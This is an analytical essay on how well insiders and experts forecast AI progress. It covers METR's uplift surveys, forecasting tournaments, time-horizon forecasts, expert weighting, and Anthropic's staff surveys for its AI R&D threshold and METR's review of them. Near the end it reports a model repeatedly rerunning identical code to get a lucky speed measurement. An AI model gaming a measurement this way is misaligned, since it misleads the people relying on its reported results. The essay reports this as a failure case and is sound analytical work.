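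The explanation about different kinds of work is easier to test, because survey respondents already reported how they divide their time and how heavily they use AI for each activity. METR notes that it could use these answers to estimate a plausible range for each person's uplift. For example, if AI helps only with work that used to take a fifth of someone's time on their old tasks, it can't speed up those tasks overall by more than 1.25x, even if that work now takes no time.

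The formal methods help less here. The surprisingly popular rule works only when a question has the same correct answer for everybody, and uplift varies from person to person. The truth serum might make people answer more carefully, but the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were presumably sincere when they said, wrongly, that AI had sped them up. Splitting error into bias, information and noise would require measuring many people's gains. The follow-up survey METR wants to run could compare people's forecasts with their later reports, but both could contain the same mistake.

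### When the evidence is secret

The most useful check on the engineer's 70% is to ask for her reasons, but outsiders often can't get them. Her evidence may be an unreleased model, an unfixed security flaw or a method the company wants to hide from competitors. The company could reasonably object that a forecast shouldn't be trusted less merely because its evidence is confidential. But outsiders can't fully trust it just because the company asks them to, since they couldn't tell it from an unsupported guess.

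A company can still show confidential evidence to selected reviewers. In his post on Anthropic's poll, Greenblatt proposes that the company publish its reasons with sensitive parts removed, or let third parties review its model of AI progress privately. He would also like an outside body to survey or interview employees, managers and leaders, ideally in the same way at every developer. Such a reviewer could apply most of the checks in this section by looking at the test result, finding out who had seen it, and asking the engineer about a later date or a harder task.

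Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about them than from a representative sample. His impression was that such people at Anthropic put the uplift closer to 1.5x than to the poll's 4x, though he offers no data. METR similarly recommends asking managers and researchers who study productivity. Both suggestions favour people with considered views but risk selecting people who have all read the same arguments.

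The developer usually chooses the reviewer and decides what to show them. A reviewer who sees one impressive test may not learn about five failed ones. The review report should state what the reviewer asked to see and what the developer refused to provide.

An outsider without access to the engineer's evidence can still give her forecast some weight. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that her 70% rests on good evidence, and would otherwise forecast 40% based on the trend. His own forecast should then be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40%, or 55%. If a reviewer he trusts confirms that the test took place and went as she described, he might raise the 50% to 90%, and his forecast would rise to 67%.

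## What scored forecasts show about experts and insiders

An outsider who can't see the evidence behind the engineer's 70% could still check how her past forecasts turned out. If her private information is useful, she should forecast better than well-informed outsiders on the questions it bears on, such as what her company's next model will do, and about as well as they do on other questions. She is probably a better forecaster in general if she beats them on both kinds of question. If she doesn't beat them on either, her inside evidence is weaker than she thinks, or she uses it badly.

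AI developers don't appear to have published a comparison like this. The closest parallel is from US intelligence. According to a popular claim, *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, beat analysts with access to secret information by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* corrects this claim. The forecasts that beat the analysts' came from the best method of combining the predictions of a research team's volunteers, while the analysts' came from a prediction market, so part of the gap was due to how the forecasts were combined. The same review found few good studies comparing forecasters with experts, and in the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Secret information may still help, but it is hard to find a case where it clearly did.

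### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups gave low probabilities to the progress that AI went on to make:

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
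|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (expert-level knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is treated as one forecast, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but these four outcomes can't show whether they knew more. AI did better than expected in all four, so anyone generally enthusiastic about technology would have scored well.

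The climate questions suggest that enthusiasm for technology partly explains the experts' advantage on AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This is consistent with much of their advantage on AI coming from a lucky bias, though different experts may have answered the two sets of questions.

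Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat trend extrapolation. A developer that wants to know whether its staff's forecasts add information should therefore compare them with trend extrapolation as well as with other people's forecasts.

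### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute now runs a larger and more frequent survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. The respondents in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists, 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Panelists give numerical forecasts and can explain them in writing. Most of the experts don't work at AI companies, so LEAP tests expertise more than inside knowledge.

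Few of its questions have resolved, because many run to 2030 or beyond. One of the first results was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

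The forecasts did miss, but less dramatically than the 33% score suggests. The test's problems change over time, and the 33% was on the set from the third quarter of 2025, so later scores could be lower. The institute says the question will still resolve at 33% or more, since it is about the best result. A reader's comment on the institute's post notes that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. When many models take the test, the best score will often be a lucky one.

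LEAP's spring 2026 survey asked about METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a given success rate. The best model's horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median forecasts:

| | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
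|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. With almost eight months of the year left, the best model had already passed the public's median forecast and come close to the other two. Any further progress that METR can measure this year would make all three medians too low.

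The experts' medians for the two dates also imply that progress will suddenly become four or five times slower after December 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by that December requires the horizon to double about every seven months, while going from 3.4 hours to 8 hours in 2030 requires it to double only every 29 to 39 months. These forecasts aren't incoherent, and medians can hide what individuals believe, but few people would forecast such an abrupt slowdown if asked about it directly. The experts may have based the first answer on the recent trend and the second on a feeling that eight hours is a long way off.

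The panel can also show how the same people change their minds. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters had started lower, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved.

Some forecasting questions don't resolve even when something very similar to the event happens. In the next survey, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that on 12 June, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count as restricting an initial release because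 Anthropic had already released the models.

### METR's staff forecast their own measurements

METR's employees don't build the leading models, but they have inside knowledge of how METR measures them. In late 2025, when METR's latest result was a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, one of its researchers informally polled colleagues on how long the horizon would be by the end of 2026. A comment on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, a public prediction market, reproduces the results. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. Both forecasts were conditional on METR still reporting a similar measure, which respondents thought was about 60% likely.

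The two forecasts are coherent because the higher threshold has the lower probability. Together they imply a 39% chance of a horizon between 16 and 32 hours and a 32% chance of 16 hours or less. Two people skipped the second question, but their missing answers can't be masking a conflict in the averages. Even if both gave 100% for 16 hours, the other ten averaged about 62% for it, well above their 29% average for 32 hours. Individuals could still have contradicted themselves.

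The staff's answers imply a median of roughly 22 hours. After 13 months, the horizon would have reached about 10 hours if it had kept doubling every seven months, or about 26 hours if it had doubled every four months. The staff's median was closer to the faster of these two public trends, so they could have reached it without private information.

Outsiders seem to have expected much the same. One copy of the Manifold market gave a median of about 13 hours for models released by the end of August 2026. Four more months at the two doubling rates would raise that to between 19 and 25 hours, a range that includes the staff's 22. But the two forecasts aren't independent, because the traders could read the staff poll in the comments.

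In May 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", but warned that its existing tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 16-hour question will therefore probably resolve yes, which would give the forecast a Brier score of about 0.10. Those tasks can't establish whether any model exceeds 32 hours.

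*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update with much longer tasks that METR released in November. Changing the tasks can change a model's estimate. When METR (2026) previously changed its tasks, in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent estimates by up to 20%. A model measured at 25 hours on one set of tasks could be measured at 39 on another, so whoever scores the 32-hour question must first decide whether the new measure is similar enough to the old one. The staff's 60% suggests that they expected this problem, and it may be the part of the poll where their inside knowledge mattered most.

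Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a rare account of how such a forecast goes wrong. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the same measure, with a 20% chance of a figure below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above 40. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then guessed that the true end-of-year figure would be above 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

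She traces the mistake to a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year. That gave her 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Using public data, she could have calculated 43 hours from the published trend since 2024, or 54 hours from the trend for 2025 alone.

### Forecasts about Anthropic

The best-known forecast by an AI developer is hard to score. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It described these systems as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. They would also be able to use every interface available to a person working on a computer, work on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and other machines through digital connections.

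As of December 2026, the forecast has a few months left. Models can do some very long software tasks, but the evidence that they can do research is weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. On this evidence, the forecast seems more likely to be wrong than to come true on time, at least if "Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines" is read strictly. Anthropic gave no probability and named no judge, so it could claim partial success while a critic called the same outcome a failure.

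METR was able to compare inside and outside views when it spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news article on the study, reports that capabilities on a benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because it included models Anthropic hadn't released.

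Outsiders had expected less. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team didn't expect substantial acceleration before the study and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Inside information therefore seems to have mattered. But the staff's estimates were no better a guide. In informal polls, they said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The useful inside information was in the company's data, and the polls didn't capture it.

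### Weighting experts by their record

If some experts have better records, a group forecast could give them more weight. Coherence weighting and the surprisingly popular rule try to find well-informed people when nobody knows the answers. Roger Cooke's *classical model*, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), instead tests people on questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't.

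Each expert gives three numbers for every quantity: one that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These divide the scale into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers. For each range, let *p* be this expected share and *s* the share of answers that actually fell there. The analyst calculates

*D* = Σ *s* × log(*s* / *p*)

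The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For *N* questions, the analyst finds it by comparing 2*ND* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Informativeness measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. If *r* is the share of the whole plausible scale that a range covers, it is

Σ *p* × log(*p* / *r*)

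The expert's weight is calibration times informativeness, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. Suppose three engineers each estimate 20 test scores on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the example simple, each gives the same three numbers every time:

| | 5%, 50% and 95% points | Answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 40% |
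| Fay | 30, 50, 70 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 60% |
| Eli | 40, 50, 60 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.15 | Under 0.1% |

Dana is perfectly calibrated but vague. Fay is slightly overconfident but gets more weight than Dana because her ranges are narrower. Eli sounds the most precise, but half the answers fell outside his 90% ranges, so he has almost no influence. Faking precision with narrow ranges doesn't help an expert, because calibration can fall by a factor of thousands while informativeness rises only by a factor of a few.

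The evidence mostly favours performance weighting. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies in 2017. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, it still beat equal weighting in 26 studies on a measure that combines calibration and informativeness. But it did worse on calibration alone, so the gain came from narrower forecasts. In a 2008 comment, Robert Clemen held out one question at a time in 14 studies and found no statistically significant advantage for performance weighting.

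A developer would also struggle to find good test questions. Published benchmark scores won't work, because staff may remember them. Results from another team's unreleased model might work, but they would test knowledge of today's models, while a safety decision may depend on a forecast for 2028.

### Why a short record may not carry over

People who expect little to change tend to score well on short-term questions. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening each year, and a cautious forecaster says 2%. On one-year questions, her expected Brier score is 0.096, barely worse than the 0.090 of someone who knows the true chance, and it would take many years of results to tell them apart. Over ten years, her 2% adds up to 18%, while the true chance is 65%. Her expected score on a ten-year question is therefore 0.45, compared with 0.23 for someone who knows the true chance.

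The tournament results fit this worry. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters didn't favour either the optimists or the pessimists. Short-run skill may still help with long questions, but we can't yet use it to decide which side to believe. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

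Equal proportional increases in a measure can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but longer tasks became steadily harder. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who correctly forecast the first increase might have been extending a trend through a range where progress was easy.

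People who forecast AI benchmark scores well may not be as good at forecasting how AI will perform on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of real research tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. If he is right, an accurate forecast of test scores could lead to a very inaccurate forecast of automated research.

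Conditional questions can partly bridge the gap because researchers can check them once the nearer event happens, as with conditional trees. In a pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up if certain evaluation results occurred.

### What a laboratory would need to record

A fair comparison of insiders' and outsiders' forecasts has to start before anyone knows the answers. Both groups would answer the same questions on the same day, using the same definitions, and someone outside the company would decide how each question resolves. The company would record which relevant results each employee had seen. Some questions should cover topics where its private evidence is no help, such as a competitor's models, to show whether its staff are better forecasters in general.

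The number of questions needed to detect an insider advantage depends on how good the private information is. Suppose the public trend gives every event a 40% chance, and insiders see good news half the time and bad news the other half. If they forecast 70% after good news and 10% after bad, and events happen at those rates, their expected Brier score is 0.09 better than the trend's. A study would need about 50 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If they instead forecast 50% and 30%, and those rates are right, the improvement is only 0.01 and the study would need about 720 questions. A developer could learn within a year or two whether its staff have strong private information, but it would have little chance of detecting a slight advantage.

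uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's report on Anthropic, lists forecasts of future models' metrics among the internal data that the company shared. Such forecasts could be scored after each release if Anthropic kept the dated originals. Giving them to a reviewer before each release would protect confidential details and prevent Anthropic from publishing only the successes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that developers track AI's role in research in standard formats, which would also let outsiders compare companies' records.

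The outside forecasts may be harder to get. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) is about when Anthropic will report reaching two levels of risk from automated AI research, which its staff should be better placed to predict than outsiders. It had two forecasters in November 2025. A developer would probably have to pay outsiders to answer its questions, and give them the same public trend data that its own staff use.

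## Staff surveys in Anthropic's threshold decisions

Anthropic has acted on its employees' forecasts before anyone could score them. Between November 2025 and April 2026, it surveyed technical staff about three consecutive new models to help decide whether each could do the work of Anthropic's researchers. Only 16 to 18 people took part each time. For one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, the staff's answers were the main evidence behind the decision, and METR later examined how Anthropic had collected and reported them.

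### Why Anthropic turned to its staff

When the surveys began, Anthropic's safety framework had a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. Anthropic worried that such a model could speed up AI progress until the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer worked, and that it might be an early sign that AI could soon automate research in other fields. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to explain in writing what risks would arise if the model pursued goals of its own, and how the company had made those risks acceptable.

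Anthropic used to rely on automated tests of small pieces of a researcher's job to decide whether a model had reached the threshold. A model that failed at the pieces couldn't do the whole job, so the tests could show that a model was below the threshold. They couldn't show that a model had reached it, because a model that passed might still be unable to do the rest of the job, such as working for weeks on vague instructions and cooperating with colleagues.

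They stopped ruling it out in November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set beforehand. The table gives results for that model and two later ones, mostly from a comparison Anthropic published in April 2026. The hours are Anthropic's estimates of how long an expert would need to reach the reference score.

| Task | Reference score | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
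|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a piece of low-level code run faster | 300 times as fast (40 hours) | 252 | 190, or 427 with an experimental set-up | 399 |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times as fast (4–8 hours) | 17 | 34 | 52 |
| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests (40 hours) | 69% | 66% | 77% |
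| A set of small research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

The tests also gave inconsistent results. Opus 4.5 passed most of the tests for AI R&D-4 but narrowly missed the pass mark for an easier checkpoint, solving 21 of 45 hard software problems. Anthropic said it might build longer tests, but might also have to rely more on expert judgement, as it already did for other risks.

### Claude Opus 4.5: a survey of heavy users

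For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical employees, mostly from its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and kept notes on what it did well and badly. They then estimated how much more productive it made them, and said whether it could completely automate the job of a junior machine-learning researcher.

Anthropic's rule was to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold if fewer than half the survey participants thought it could do an entry-level researcher's job and the median productivity boost was below 3x. No participant thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with meaningful caveats. The median productivity gain was 100%, or 2x, and the mean was 220%.

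This rule was lenient, because Anthropic could have treated the threshold as uncrossed even if eight of the 18 participants had said that the model already did a junior researcher's whole job. None of them said so, so the leniency made no difference. The result is also more convincing because the participants were heavy users of the tool, who probably think more highly of it than colleagues who rarely use it.

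Anthropic didn't want its compliance to depend on such close calls. For every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report of the kind that AI R&D-4 would require. Wrongly concluding that a model hadn't reached the threshold would then do less harm, since the company would have written the report anyway.

### Claude Opus 4.6: from five to none

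Anthropic relied more on the next survey, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had passed most of the remaining tests, and Anthropic wrote that its determination rested "primarily" on the survey. The company asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months. It asked them to assume improvements in tooling and in scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions.

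This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance. It explained that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, so their answers would give a distorted picture of the company as a whole. Anthropic acknowledged that people who have used a model less are also less able to judge it, and said it wanted to survey a wider range of staff in future.

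Eleven of the 16 respondents said a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. If "unlikely" means anything below 50%, "likely" means anything from 50% to 100%, and "already possible" means 100%, the average probability was between 22% and 66%.

Anthropic then contacted all five people who had not answered "unlikely", because several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with that response. Some had said the model was unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help, and others had reported that it did very little for their productivity.

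The first of these conflicts looks like a real contradiction. Entry-level researchers have to complete week-long tasks, so a model that can't complete them can't replace one, provided both questions concern the same date. Low uplift is weaker evidence of a mistake, because a senior engineer might gain little from a model that could do a junior colleague's job, just as she might gain little from another junior colleague.

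After the follow-up, Anthropic reported that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a replacement within three months. It said that the five had either been "forecasting an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic on reflection. It expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous with later models.

The explanation is believable, because AI researchers often give very different answers to questions that should have similar ones, and "drop-in replacement" can be interpreted in different ways. One person might picture an agent that completes most of the tickets a new employee would receive, while another pictures a colleague who notices that a project is pointless. But if five of the 16 people misread the question or answered too quickly, some of the 11 who said "unlikely" may have done the same.

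The follow-up probably didn't change the decision. Anthropic had set no rule in advance this time, but it expected that a model over the threshold would get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company. Five positive answers out of 16 would hardly have fit that description, and would also have passed the "fewer than half" part of the rule for Opus 4.5. The follow-up did change how strong the evidence looked. A reader would learn much more about disagreement inside Anthropic from "11 to 5" than from "0 of 16".

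Anthropic published both sets of figures. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said the margin was unclear. Participants thought the model had enough "raw power" for some entry-level work but lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and was bad at revising its plans. Anthropic found support for this view in its internal use of the model, which included many real research tasks that the model had failed to complete but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

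### METR's review of the evidence

The same survey supported a broader claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at "very low", partly because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all the activities that research requires. Automating all of them would be harder than replacing an entry-level researcher, so evidence that the model could not replace one also supports the broader claim. How strongly it does so depends on how much evidence the survey provided.

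Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR had access to the survey questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations. It published two versions of its review in May, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR rates an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim and "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

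| Issue | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest available answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be badly calibrated about what AI does for their work | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" (original version only) | Significant |
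| Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
| The title and wording of the survey may have encouraged low answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The report omitted the word "modest" when describing the assumed scaffolding improvements (original version only) | Minor |

The lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", did not distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance. If everyone who chose it believed the chance was 45%, Anthropic would still report that nobody thought the threshold was met, just as it would if they all believed it was 1%. But a 45% chance of an AI system replacing researchers within three months would be hard to reconcile with a very low risk.

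METR learned in correspondence that one of the five people Anthropic had contacted never directly said the chance was below 50%. Anthropic felt this person was "clearly answering something different" and included them in the statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. More accurately, according to METR, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

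This correction also implies that at least one person went from saying that a replacement was already possible to giving it less than a 50% chance within three months. Two people had originally said it was already possible, and only one of the five didn't give a new answer. New evidence is unlikely to have caused such a large change, so the person had probably understood the question differently, as Anthropic said, or had never had a firm opinion about it.

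The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 refers to the stricter safeguards that might follow. The survey's opening, in bold, described staff's answers as one of the main inputs for ruling that level "out or in". METR didn't object to explaining the purpose, but thought the title and opening could plausibly make employees more likely to give answers that ruled ASL-4 out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Respondents see the company's own forecast in that phrase before they make theirs, which encourages them to anchor on it.

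METR treated the selective follow-up as a minor issue because it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it warned that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. Selective follow-up can also skew the results even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose two people tick "likely" by mistake and two others tick "unlikely" by mistake. The errors cancel out in the total. If the company then questions only the people who ticked "likely", it correctly fixes two errors but leaves the other two, so the total number of people who think a replacement is likely is now too low by two.

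The sample of 16 was too small to conclude much about the company as a whole. If one in six of Anthropic's technical staff had believed the threshold was met, a random group of 16 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. The actual group wasn't random, which adds to the uncertainty.

METR also doubted that people could answer the question well, however Anthropic worded it. In METR's own trial, experienced programmers had been wrong about whether AI made them faster. Anthropic's staff had to judge what a model might do after three months of improvements, which was a more remote question. METR was especially sceptical of answers from people who hadn't spent much time with the model.

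Another objection, which would apply even if every answer had been accurate, is that AI could become dangerous before it fully automated research. METR thought AI progress could speed up massively, bringing the dangers Anthropic was worried about, if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

### What METR recommended, and why it still agreed

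METR recommended letting staff give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "Very unlikely" for chances below 1%. It also recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and a clear account of what access each person had to the model and for how long. Several of these changes would take almost no effort. If staff gave percentages and answered a few linked questions, an analyst could also check whether each person's answers were coherent.

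Besides surveys, METR suggested looking at measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of training methods over time and spending on the various inputs to AI research.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. It relied mostly on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important scientific field after months of public use. Private information from Anthropic, such as examples of the model's mistakes, also helped but wasn't enough by itself.

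Most of the record of public use didn't exist when Anthropic published its conclusion in February, so it is better evidence for the conclusion than for the method Anthropic used to reach it. A company that must decide before a release, or that never releases the model widely, can't rely on months of public use in which outsiders fail to automate a science.

METR's independence was limited because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and METR says it wants future agreements to cover only the redaction of sensitive details.

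### Claude Mythos Preview: the survey becomes secondary

By April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had changed the threshold. Under the new version of its safety framework, it would consider AI research automated if a model could either substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. In its survey, Anthropic still asked staff about replacing an entry-level researcher or engineer.

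The old question is useful for only part of the new threshold. A model that can replace every researcher can also replace the entry-level ones, so the probability of replacing an entry-level researcher is an upper limit on the probability of replacing them all. It is not an upper limit on the probability of doubling the pace of progress, because a model could do a few important tasks very well and still be unable to do an entry-level researcher's job.

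Anthropic thought this possibility unlikely. So much talent and computing power already goes into improving AI that, in its view, a dramatic acceleration would require either very broad abilities or extreme strength in areas central to AI research. It expected staff to notice such extreme strength easily. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on the judgement of people at the company rather than on anything the survey measured.

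One of the 18 people surveyed thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement, and four thought Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of qualifying as one with three months of work on its scaffolding.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 18 |
| "Already a replacement" | 0 | 2 | 1 |
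| 50% or more within three months | – | 3 | 4 |
| After follow-up | – | 0, with one person not answering directly | No follow-up |

If the one and the four are different people, we can work out limits for the group's average probability. The person who thought the model already qualified counts as 100%, and the four count as 50% each. The other 13 could have given anything from 0% to just under 50%. The limits are then

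lowest average = (1 × 100% + 4 × 50% + 13 × 0%) / 18 ≈ 17%

highest average = (1 × 100% + 4 × 50% + 13 × 50%) / 18 ≈ 53%

If the four meant "at least 50%" rather than exactly 50%, the upper limit rises to about 64%. Even the lower limit is far from negligible, although one confident person accounts for a third of it. This doesn't show that the average is the right forecast. The person who said "already" may have had an easier job in mind, and nobody asked whether they did.

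Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but it did not hold one this time. The Opus 4.6 precedent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic went back only to people who had given high answers, so the count could only fall or stay the same. It is still unknown whether the count would fall if Anthropic questioned everyone, or a random half. Anthropic gave no reason for skipping the follow-up, although METR had sent it a list of objections on 25 March, two weeks before the new results came out.

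The results are also surprisingly similar to the earlier ones. Before the follow-up, 31% of respondents gave Opus 4.6 at least a 50% chance, and 28% gave Mythos Preview at least that, although Anthropic described the new model as a striking leap. With samples this small, the difference between the percentages has a standard error of about 16 points, so the survey could have missed a large shift in opinion. The groups may also have contained different people. Either way, the survey was poor at detecting change from one model to the next, which a developer would badly want it to do.

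Anthropic treated the survey as consistent with its conclusion but relied mainly on its employees' experience of using Mythos Preview heavily in their daily work. The model did not seem close to being able to substitute for them, especially for senior researchers. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety framework, made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic said the decision was informed but its basis was hard to explain to outsiders.

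Anthropic published three examples of failures to illustrate this. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some after asking it to check its work. In another, it was supposed to make a program faster and ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. Few competent junior researchers would behave like this. But Anthropic found the examples by searching reports of problems, so they don't show how often the model fails. A model could also have these faults and still speed up research considerably.

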